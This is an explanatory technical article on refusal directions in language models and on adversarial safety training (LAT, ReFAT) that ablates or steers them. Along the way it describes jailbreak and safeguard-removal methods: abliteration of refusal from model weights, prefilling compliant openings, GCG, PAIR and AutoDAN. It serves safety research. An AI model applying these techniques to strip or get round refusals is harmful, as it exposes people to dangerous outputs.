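# Safety training with adversaries that ablate or steer known safety directions

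## Refusal directions, latent perturbations and adversarial training

Safety training with targeted adversaries is a family of methods for making a large language model's refusals harder to break. During training, these methods alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. They remove or shift a component that researchers have already linked to refusal or harmfulness, and train the model to answer safely despite the change. The methods draw on interpretability research, which looks for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, and on adversarial training, an older technique in which a model learns from the worst cases an attacker can construct.

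In ordinary refusal training, developers collect harmful requests, pair each one with a refusal, and fine-tune the model to make those refusals more probable. They usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. This training helps much more with plain harmful requests than with jailbreaks, which are prompts or manipulations built to get a harmful answer out of a safety-trained model. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) applied ordinary refusal training to Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The share of plain harmful requests that drew a harmful response fell from 41.1% to 13.5%. Under GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to the request, the share fell only from 63.5% to 57.5%.

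### Refusal as a direction in the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it the outputs of an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Because every layer reads from and writes to the same vector, a change at one layer reaches all the later ones.

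Many researchers hypothesise that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space, with the length of an activation's component along a direction measuring how strongly the concept is present. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argued that refusal has such a direction in each of 13 open chat models. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

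The usual estimate of the refusal direction is the difference in means. For a given layer and token position, one averages the activations $h(x)$ over a set of harmful prompts, averages them over a set of harmless prompts, and subtracts:

$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

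Dividing $r$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat r$. Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind and took the activations at the template tokens between the user's instruction and the model's answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not refuse. This can give a different vector, because models refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones.

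Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes the collapse of refusal onto one direction partly to training data in which many refusals begin with the same word. At the last layer, the gradient of the training loss on the first token $t$ of a refusal is $-w_t + Wp$, where $w_t$ is the output vector for that token, $W$ holds the output vectors of the whole vocabulary and $p$ is the model's current prediction. If every refusal in the data opens with the same token, every example contributes the same term $-w_t$, and training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts the same way. In Labunets's experiments, more varied openings were associated with refusals that were harder to remove by deleting one vector. The evidence comes from a single model with one billion parameters, so the mechanism is only plausible for larger models.

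Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, as *Minionese* (2026) describes.

### Ablation and steering, worked by hand

Directional ablation deletes whatever component an activation has along the chosen direction:

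$$h' = h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r$$

Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction, with a strength $\alpha$ that the experimenter picks:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat r$$

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two to show the arithmetic. Suppose activations average $(5, 2)$ on harmful prompts and $(1, 2)$ on harmless ones. The difference in means is $r = (4, 0)$, and the unit direction is $\hat r = (1, 0)$. One harmful prompt has the activation $h = (3, 4)$.

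Ablation subtracts the activation's component along the direction. For $\hat r = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 4)$, that component is $\hat r^\top h = 1 \cdot 3 + 0 \cdot 4 = 3$, so subtracting $3\hat r$ leaves $(0, 4)$. Arditi and colleagues repeat this at every layer and position so that no later layer can reintroduce the component.

Setting an activation's component along the refusal direction to zero can leave the activation unlike those from either harmful or harmless prompts. This happens in the example, where harmless prompts have a component of 1. In small early tests, Yu and colleagues saw the model's performance drop markedly with plain zeroing, so they defined ablation as setting the component to its average on harmless prompts. Under this definition, $(3, 4)$ becomes $(1, 4)$.

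Steering the same activation with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(3, 4) + 2 \cdot (1, 0) = (5, 4)$, which is further towards refusal. Steering with $\alpha = -2$ gives $(1, 4)$. Arditi and colleagues induce refusal by adding the whole unnormalised vector $r$. In the example, this moves an average harmless activation from $(1, 2)$ to $(5, 2)$, the harmful average.

Ablation removes each activation's component along the direction, while steering shifts every activation by the same amount. Ablation also moves a second harmful prompt at $(1, 4)$ to $(0, 4)$, but steering with $\alpha = -3$, which would have zeroed the first prompt's component, overshoots to $(-2, 4)$. Steering therefore needs a tuned strength, unlike ablation.

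Directions can also come from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as the harmfulness of a request, from an activation. A linear probe computes $w^\top h + b$ and converts the result into a probability, so its weight vector $w$ is a direction that one can ablate or steer. The refusal direction works as a crude probe, since Yu and colleagues describe the component along it as a linear predictor of harmfulness. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

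A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them, $h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where most coefficients $f_i$ are zero. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used such features to split refusal into a core shared by all kinds of refusal and features specific to particular categories.

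### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard formulation of adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested optimisation problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $L$ its loss on the correct answer $y$, and $S$ the set of changes the adversary may make to the input, such as all changes below a certain size. The inner problem is the attack, which finds the change in $S$ that raises the loss most. The outer problem is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. If the worst loss over $S$ is small, no attack in $S$ succeeds, but there is no guarantee about attacks outside $S$.

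For refusal, Yu and colleagues replace the loss with a score that compares two answers to a harmful request $x$, a safe one and a harmful one. The adversary changes the activations $H_x$ and leaves the prompt alone:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S} \; \log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid H_x + \delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid H_x + \delta)\Big]$$

The inner step picks the perturbation that most favours the harmful answer over the safe one, and the outer step trains the model to prefer the safe answer under that perturbation. (Yu and colleagues print the score as a quotient of the two log-probabilities. Both are negative, so the quotient would fall as refusal became likelier; the difference has the sign that their argument needs.)

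### The gradient-based latent adversary

Searching for adversarial prompts is slow because tokens are discrete, so an adversary cannot adjust a prompt in small steps along a gradient. Attacking the activations avoids this problem because they are continuous. Vision researchers had trained against perturbed hidden layers since at least 2018, and Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn had discussed the idea as a safety measure in posts between 2019 and 2022.

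Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied latent adversarial training (LAT) to a chat model, Llama-2-7b-chat, perturbing the residual stream at layer 4 of 32. Their untargeted adversary raised the loss on the desired text without aiming at any particular bad output. They explicitly meant the perturbations to stand in for failures that nobody had yet found, rather than for an attacker with access to the activations, on the theory that a bad behaviour that is hard to trigger with a prompt may be easy to trigger by perturbing activations. The perturbations only approximate such failures, because some of the activations they produce correspond to no prompt.

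In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary a specific harmful answer as its target. Each training example consists of a harmful prompt, a refusal and a harmful answer.

1. With the weights frozen, the adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the residual stream at the prompt's token positions. It leaves the answer's positions alone, because attacker and model are working towards different answers.
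2. It computes the attack loss, $-\log p(y_{\text{harm}}) - \log(1 - p(y_{\text{safe}}))$, which is low when the harmful answer is likely and the refusal unlikely, and moves $\delta$ a small step against the gradient of that loss.
3. If $\delta$ has grown longer than a limit $\varepsilon$, the adversary shrinks it back to length $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a perturbation of $(-1.2, 0.9)$, whose length is 1.5, becomes $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Alternating between gradient step and shrinking is projected gradient descent, the same search that Mądry and colleagues used on images.
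4. After several such steps the perturbation stays fixed, and the trainer updates the weights on the same loss with the two answers swapped. A further term, computed on harmless conversations without any perturbation, keeps the model useful.

Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from attacking several layers at once than from attacking one, and settled on four, spread roughly evenly through the network. In Llama-2-7B-chat these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit on the size of the perturbation. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that this limit is hard to interpret or to choose on principle, and that results depend on the layer. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trying a range of values. Searching for perturbations also adds computation. Yu and colleagues count 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the model for LAT, compared with one of each for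 plain refusal training.

LAT made models more resistant to jailbreak prompts, but it also reshaped the refusal direction. Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that a LAT-trained Llama 2 7B was better than conventionally trained versions at withstanding refusal directions taken from other models, but more vulnerable to one computed on the model itself after training.

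### Putting a known direction in place of the search

A targeted adversary keeps the outer step and drops the inner search. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, set out both kinds of adversary in one notation. Each adds to the activation a vector of fixed length $\lambda$ in some direction $\epsilon^*$:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\frac{\epsilon^*}{\lVert \epsilon^* \rVert}$$

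LAT optimises $\epsilon^*$ to maximise the probability of the harmful answer. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), the method of Yu and colleagues, instead sets $\epsilon^*$ to the mean activation on harmless prompts minus the mean on harmful ones, which is the refusal direction with its sign reversed. Computing this takes only a few extra forward passes and no gradient.

With the numbers used above, $\epsilon^* = (1, 2) - (5, 2) = (-4, 0)$. A push of length $\lambda = 3$ in this direction moves $(3, 4)$ to $(0, 4)$, as ablation does. The notation describes a push of fixed length, but ReFAT ablates. If the activation were $(5, 4)$, a push of length 3 would leave a component of 2 along the refusal direction, while ablation would leave none. A gradient search might well settle on the perturbation $(-0.8, 0.6)$ from step 3, whose second component lies off the refusal direction and is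 never tried by an adversary confined to $(1, 0)$.

In the terms of Mądry and colleagues, the set $S$ has shrunk from a ball around the activation to a single point, or to a line if the steering strength may vary, so the formal guarantee covers less. The training might still protect against other attacks, most obviously if they act through the same direction, but only experiments can show whether it does. Chen and colleagues doubt that the attacks overlap enough, because in their view removing one refusal direction mostly produces straightforward compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also work through role-play, code or other languages.

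Here, a targeted adversary is one whose perturbation is fixed or confined by a known direction, feature or probe. Sheshadri and colleagues instead use "targeted" for an adversary that aims at a particular harmful answer but searches freely for the perturbation. A known direction may become outdated as the weights change. ReFAT recomputes it every few steps, while *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) computes it once before training, because directions estimated during training proved unstable.

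### Intervening in training and intervening in use

Ablating the refusal direction can serve as a defence or an attack, depending on when it happens. During training, the weights have to adapt to the ablation, which the trainer then removes. Yu and colleagues run their finished models with no intervention. An operator could instead steer towards refusal every time the model runs, which leaves the weights unchanged and protects the model only while the operator controls it. An attacker who has the weights can ablate the refusal direction while the model runs, without retraining it.

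Abliteration makes that attack permanent by editing the weights. The attacker replaces every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - \hat r \hat r^\top W$, so the model can no longer write along $\hat r$. Arditi and colleagues, who call this edit weight orthogonalization, showed that it is equivalent to ablating $\hat r$ at every layer and position. Prefilling needs less access. The attacker forces the answer to begin with compliant words ("Sure, here is how") and lets the model continue.

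Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack, as scored by a judge, which is usually another model. The choice of judge can affect ASR as much as the attack does. When Sheshadri and colleagues prefilled answers of the original Llama-2-7B-chat, the ASR was 27.7% according to one automated judge and 59.4% according to another, so ASR figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and researchers measure it on prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest and OR-Bench. A low ASR means little without a measure of over-refusal, because a model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero.

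## Choosing a direction and testing that it controls refusal

Researchers must choose a direction before training can attack it. The difference in means gives a different vector at every layer and token position, and a vector that separates harmful from harmless prompts may not affect the model's answers. Arditi and colleagues therefore choose among these vectors by intervening on the model.

### From contrasting prompts to a single vector

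Arditi and colleagues took harmful prompts from the public collections AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They set aside 32 more prompts of each kind to compare the candidate directions.

Generating full answers for every candidate would be slow, so they estimate refusal from the probabilities of the answer's first token. Each model's refusals begin with one or two characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Let $P$ be the total probability of these tokens at the start of the answer. The refusal metric is the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, which is 0 when $P$ is 50% and −4 when $P$ is about 2%.

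Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens between the instruction and the answer, which makes 160 candidates. Each candidate receives three scores:

| Score | Intervention | Prompts | Quantity | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Ablate at all layers | Harmful | Average refusal metric | As low as possible |
| Induce | Add at the candidate's own layer | Harmless | Average refusal metric | Above 0 |
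| KL | Ablate at all layers | Harmless | Change in the next-token probabilities (KL divergence) | Below 0.1 |

A low bypass score alone is weak evidence that a direction controls refusal, because a model also stops refusing when an intervention reduces its output to gibberish. The KL limit screens out directions whose removal does this kind of damage. The induce score screens out directions when removing them disrupts refusal but adding them does not produce it.

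Arditi and colleagues also exclude the last fifth of the layers, because directions there can be close to the output vectors of individual tokens. Deleting such a direction might stop the model from writing "I" without affecting whatever led it to refuse. They choose the remaining candidate with the lowest bypass score as the refusal direction.

The winning layer was 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, so a layer that works for one model is a poor guide to another. The margins also vary. The induce score was 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, which barely passed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) applied the same tests to 12 models with one billion parameters. They found no acceptable candidate in five of them and dropped the KL limit for those five.

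A poor choice of prompts can also distort the direction, because the difference in means captures every systematic difference between the two sets. Chang and colleagues drew on the same public collections and found that 84% of their harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. When they computed a difference in means at the last token of the instruction, the direction mostly tracked how prompts ended. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the identity of that token explained 97 to 99% of the variance along the direction. It explained only 19 to 57% of the variance along a direction computed at the last template token, just before the answer.

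### What the direction controls in 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues ran the procedure on chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ablated the chosen direction while each model answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and added it while the model answered 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Because an incoherent answer also lacks these phrases, another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether answers were harmful.

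Both interventions worked in all 13 models. For example, adding the direction made Gemma 7B decline to list the health benefits of yoga and warn that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Their results on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with a standard set of attacks, qualify the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. With the direction removed from its weights, Qwen 7B had an ASR of 79.2%, about the same as under GCG (79.5%), which optimises a separate suffix for each request. After the same edit, Llama-2 70B had an ASR of 4.4% with its default system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the conversation, and 62.9% without it. An attacker who holds the weights can leave the system prompt out, so the higher figure is the relevant one for security. The lower figure suggests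 that instructions in the prompt can prevent harmful answers without relying on the deleted direction.

The edit did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues present the work as an existence proof and concede that their extraction method relies on heuristics. They do not know what the direction represents, and suggest that it could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

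### Whether jailbreaks act on the same direction

Training against an ablated direction can help against jailbreak prompts only to the extent that those prompts work through the same direction. Arditi and colleagues found preliminary evidence that some do, using a single adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They appended the suffix to 128 harmful instructions and compared the result with random suffixes of the same length. The adversarial suffix reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless prompts, while the random suffixes left it high. With the adversarial suffix, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix.

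Yu and colleagues tested the idea more broadly, with four attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Besides GCG, they used PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request until it succeeds; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm; and a fixed set of jailbreak templates written by people. They started from 400 HarmBench requests and kept those for which an attack succeeded. For each attack $A$ and layer, they computed the average shift in activation that it caused:

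$$s_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} h(A(x)) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} h(x)$$

They then measured the cosine similarity between $s_A$ and $-r$, the refusal direction with its sign reversed. Their baseline was the difference between two random halves of the combined harmful and harmless prompts. For all four attacks, the similarity was well above the baseline except in the earliest layers.

A cosine well above chance can leave much of the shift unexplained. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, harmful prompts average $(5, 2)$ and the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$. An attack that moves the average to $(2, 5)$ causes a shift of $(-3, 3)$, whose cosine with $(-1, 0)$ is 0.71. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the shift's squared length that lies along the refusal direction, which here is one half. The rest of the shift could be irrelevant or part of how the jailbreak works.

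To test for a causal role, Yu and colleagues ran the successful jailbreak prompts again and reset the component along the refusal direction to its average on the original harmful requests, $\bar c$:

$$h' = h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r + \bar c\,\hat r$$

In the example, $\bar c = 5$, so the jailbroken activation $(2, 5)$ becomes $(5, 5)$. Yu and colleagues report that this change disabled nearly all the attacks. This result is much stronger evidence than the cosines, because the change leaves the attack's other effects on the activation in place.

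Even so, the result does not establish that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing this direction. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the same vector, so a large enough component may produce refusal regardless of how the jailbreak works. Resetting the component on harmless prompts would show whether the restoration repairs a specific fault or just forces refusal. Yu and colleagues did check general ability, and Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, fell only from 7.24 to 7.07. That drop is surprisingly small for an intervention that should make ordinary requests look harmful to the model. Their text attributes the scores to the restoration, but their table labels them as ablation, which would explain the small drop. This makes the check hard to interpret.

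Other work suggests that a jailbroken model could still represent a request as harmful while no longer refusing it. Arditi and colleagues note that Zou and colleagues (2023) found the representation of harmfulness largely unaffected by adversarial suffixes. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues take a harmfulness direction from the instruction's tokens and a separate refusal direction from the tokens after it. These findings are consistent with jailbreaks mainly interrupting the step from recognising harm to refusing. If that is how jailbreaks work, ablating the refusal direction imitates them better than ablating the harmfulness direction would. The harmfulness direction also warrants caution, because the confound in prompt endings is strongest at the instruction's last token.

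### Whether ablation is the worst case

Yu and colleagues make the stronger claim that ablating the refusal direction approximates the worst perturbation an adversary could apply. If so, a targeted adversary would be nearly as effective without the gradient search.

They tested this on HarmBench requests that the model refuses. For each request, they added a vector to the residual stream at all layers and scored how strongly the model preferred a refusal to a compliant answer. They did this 100 times, once with the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and 99 times with random vectors of the same length, and ranked the refusal direction by score against the random vectors. Directions from the last few layers ranked close to the extreme.

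Random vectors are a weak baseline. For a small perturbation, the change in the score is roughly proportional to the cosine between the perturbation and the score's gradient. The residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically around $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, and the best of 99 random vectors reaches about 0.04. A direction with a cosine of 0.1 to the worst-case direction would beat all 99 almost every time, yet it would change the score only about a tenth as much as the best perturbation of the same length. The ranking therefore shows only that the refusal direction is better than chance. Testing the worst-case claim would require a comparison with a perturbation optimised by gradient search under the same size limit.

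The published formulas also contain two reversals. The adversary is meant to lower the safety score, but the score is a ratio of log-probabilities, which, as noted earlier, rises as refusal becomes less likely. With log-probabilities of −2 for the refusal and −10 for the harmful answer, the score is 0.2, and an attack that swaps the two values raises it to 5. The ranking formula also adds the refusal direction, whereas an attack would subtract it. Taken literally, the two reversals cancel, because adding the direction makes refusal more likely, which lowers the score and produces the rank that Yu and colleagues interpret as close to the worst case. The experiment would then show only that adding the direction promotes refusal more than adding random vectors does. The code may have the signs right, but the formulas as printed do not support the paper's conclusion.

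The best ranks came from the last few layers, which Arditi and colleagues exclude because directions there may simply encode output tokens. A vector added that late can change the score by making "Sorry" more or less likely as the first word, without involving the earlier computation that decides whether to refuse.

### One direction or several

The difference in means yields one vector per layer and position, so it cannot show whether other directions at the same layer and position would work as well. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for such directions with a gradient-based method, refusal direction optimization (RDO). RDO freezes the model's weights and adjusts the vector until ablating it removes refusal and adding it induces refusal. Its objective comes from the causal tests that Arditi and colleagues use to select a vector.

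According to the summary in *Minionese*, the cones that this search turned up are polyhedral, which means that each contains every combination of a few basis vectors with non-negative weights:

$$C = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i r_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

If the basis vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains $(0.6, 0.8)$, so that direction also controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues add that we cannot tell from geometry alone whether two directions belong to separate mechanisms. Two vectors at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers combine them in nonlinear ways.

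Joad and colleagues, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sorted prompts into 11 refusal categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions too vague to answer, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, with several pairs close to orthogonal. Yet steering with any of them had much the same effect: the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, as the steering strength rose. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. Steering with a direction from vague questions produced expressions of confusion, while one from safety refusals produced warnings about harm.

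Joad and colleagues also tested ablation on a common pool of harmful prompts that the models had refused. Ablating the direction for ordinary safety refusals turned only 12.5% of refusals into non-refusals in Qwen-7B, 14.1% in Llama-3-8B and 1.8% in Gemma-2-9B. Ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories raised those figures to 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The 12.5% for Qwen-7B is hard to reconcile with the 79.2% ASR that Arditi and colleagues obtained by removing one safety direction from the same model. Different test prompts may explain part of the gap. Differences in how the direction was estimated may explain more, since Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts of each kind and fixed one layer and position per model for ablation, while Arditi and colleagues used 128 and tested every candidate separately.

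Sparse autoencoder features may explain why different vectors behave alike. Joad and colleagues identified each category's refusal features by how much more often they fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Directions rebuilt from these features had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of features, with a core shared across categories. Joad and colleagues also cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found "hydra" features that stay dormant until earlier refusal features are suppressed. With such backups, a feature that looks irrelevant in the intact model could take over refusal after an ablation.

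An attacker can disable refusal by removing any one of the many directions in a cone, but has to remove several if the model has backups, because refusal then survives the loss of one direction. Cones are the more troubling possibility for a defender who trains against a single vector, because the attacker can switch to another in the same cone.

Even if several directions control refusal, removing one is often enough to suppress it in models that have not been trained to resist ablation. Arditi and colleagues' results in 13 models support this, as does the mixed direction of Joad and colleagues, which is itself a single vector. Chang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. In 12 models, ablating each model's own direction raised the rate of non-refusal on plain harmful requests from 22–30% to 80–98%. Ablating a random direction in three of these models changed the rate by at most 2.5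 percentage points. This evidence gives no reason to expect that a model trained to withstand the loss of one direction would withstand the loss of another.

### Refusal directions in identically trained models

Studies of refusal usually examine one copy of each model. Chang and colleagues asked how much would change if a developer trained the same model again. They pretrained three models on each of 25 data mixtures, changing only the random seed between the three. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same training examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

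The researchers measured how often each prompt got past refusal and correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise. Two models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered it to 0.811, and different data lowered it only slightly more, to 0.779. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, compared with 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. The automated judge missed many refusals, but the researchers' own labels for four of the models showed the same pattern.

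The refusal directions also differed between pretraining runs. Among the 12 models that Chang and colleagues examined in detail, models from the same run had nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947. The average between models from different runs was −0.021, and removing another run's direction from a model had almost no effect on refusal.

Near-orthogonal vectors can still reflect the same mechanism, because each pretraining run develops its own coordinate system. To account for this, Chang and colleagues ran the same instructions through both models and fitted the rotation that best matched their activations. After this rotation, another run's direction removed refusal in 11 of the 12 models by their criterion, and on average it had 90% of the effect of the model's own direction. With a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts, it had only 4%. This suggests that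 separate runs develop similar refusal mechanisms in different coordinates. The evidence is incomplete because the rotation depended partly on template tokens common to all prompts, and some rotated vectors worked well although they aligned only moderately with any of the receiving model's candidate directions.

Even if the mechanism is similar, different jailbreaks can succeed on models from different training runs. Chang and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction accounts for this difference. For each jailbreak prompt, they measured the component along the refusal direction in one model, in standard deviations from that model's mean, and set the component in a model from another run to the same relative value. This moved the edited model's pattern of successful jailbreaks 49% of the way towards the other model's, where 100% would make the two as similar as siblings from one run.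 Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the patterns less alike. About half of the difference can therefore be attributed to one number per prompt, which supports Yu and colleagues' view that jailbreaks act on this direction but leaves much of the difference unexplained. The experiment covers one data mixture and models with one billion parameters.

The effect depended on where the researchers intervened. The 49% came from the last template token at layer 13 of 16, which the selection rule of Arditi and colleagues excludes as too late. The candidate that passed that rule in the most models was one token earlier, at layer 11, where the same edit moved the pattern by only 3% on average. The procedure can find a direction whose removal turns off refusal and still miss the location that best explains which jailbreaks succeed.

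## Training with one refusal direction removed

Once researchers have found a direction whose removal stops a model from refusing, they can remove it during fine-tuning and train the model to refuse anyway. Of the three methods that do this, ReFAT recomputes the direction as the model changes, DeepRefusal computes it once before training, and abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) removes it from a copy of the weights. The ReFAT and DeepRefusal papers disagree about whether a recomputed direction works at all.

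### How ReFAT trains a model

Yu and colleagues fine-tune on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless conversations with helpful answers. They add 150 XSTest prompts, with answers written by Llama-3-8B, to discourage over-refusal.

The loss on harmless requests is the usual one, the negative log-probability of the helpful answer. The loss on harmful requests mixes two cases:

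$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = -\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid H(x) - R)\big] \;-\; (1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid H(x))\big]$$

Here $H(x)$ stands for the activations on the request $x$, $R$ for the refusal directions of all layers, and $p$ for the probability of removing them. Suppose a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 with its activations intact and 0.1 with the directions removed. At $p = 0.5$ the loss is $0.5 \times 2.30 + 0.5 \times 0.11 \approx 1.20$, and about 96% of it comes from the ablated case. Training therefore concentrates on the ablated cases as long as the model depends on the refusal directions.

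Each training step runs as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch of harmful and harmless examples.
2. At every fourth step, it runs the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts and computes a fresh difference in means for each layer.
3. With probability 0.5, it removes these directions from the activations on the harmful prompts, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers. In the published pseudocode, a single random draw decides this for the whole batch.
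4. It adds the harmful and harmless losses and updates the weights through LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen.

On average this takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, half a forward pass more than plain refusal training.

Yu and colleagues tried four values of $p$ (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and four ranges of layers, and compared the results on 40 requests from AdvBench. They found that $p = 0.5$ best balanced safety with and without an attack, and that training was most stable when they ablated the last half or the last three quarters of the layers. Training for more than one pass over the data tended to raise ASR again, which they attribute to overfitting.

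ReFAT does not use selection tests like those of Arditi and colleagues. It removes each layer's own difference in means, whether or not that vector controls refusal, even in the final layers, which their procedure excludes. This saves considerable computation, since 160 candidates would otherwise need testing every four steps, but some of the ablations may have little effect on the model's refusals.

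### Subtraction or projection

The printed loss subtracts $R$, the whole difference in means, instead of projecting each activation as ablation does. In the two-dimensional example used earlier, harmful prompts average $(5, 2)$, harmless ones average $(1, 2)$, and the difference is $r = (4, 0)$. The candidate operations treat three harmful activations differently:

| Activation | Subtract $r$ | Project to zero | Reset to the harmless average |
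|---|---|---|---|
| $(5, 2)$ | $(1, 2)$ | $(0, 2)$ | $(1, 2)$ |
| $(3, 4)$ | $(-1, 4)$ | $(0, 4)$ | $(1, 4)$ |
| $(7, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |

Subtraction moves the average harmful activation onto the harmless average, but it preserves the differences between prompts. The third prompt keeps a component of 3 along this direction, which a model could still use to recognise the prompt as harmful. Both forms of ablation erase that information.

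Subtraction and projection differ more when repeated at many layers, because the residual stream carries each change forward. Suppose the difference in means is 4 at one layer and 5 at the next. Subtracting 4 at the first layer leaves an excess of about 1 at the next, so subtracting 5 there overshoots the harmless average by about 4. Over 24 layers, these errors could push the activations far outside their normal range. Projection does not accumulate errors this way, because a component set to zero stays at zero until a later layer writes to it.

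Yu and colleagues' description suggests that they did project out the refusal direction during training. They call the operation ablation and say they left out the term for the harmless average because computing it slowed training and barely improved the results. Without that term, the operation would simply set the component along the refusal direction to zero, which had worked badly in their early tests. Harmless prompts have components well away from zero in Llama-3-8B, but closer to zero in Gemma 2B, one of the models that Arditi and colleagues studied. Zeroing may do less damage during training because the model can adapt to the unusual activations it produces.

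Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, note that ReFAT has no public code, so its formula can't be checked against the original code. They reimplemented the method from the paper, and on five of eight models their version scored below the undefended model on a combined measure of safety and usefulness. One of several possible reasons is an ambiguity in the method's central operation.

### What ReFAT achieves under ablation

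Yu and colleagues tested their models on 400 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench while resetting the component along each layer's refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts. They averaged the scores from three automated judges. As a control, they trained the same models on the same data with $p = 0$, which is plain refusal training.

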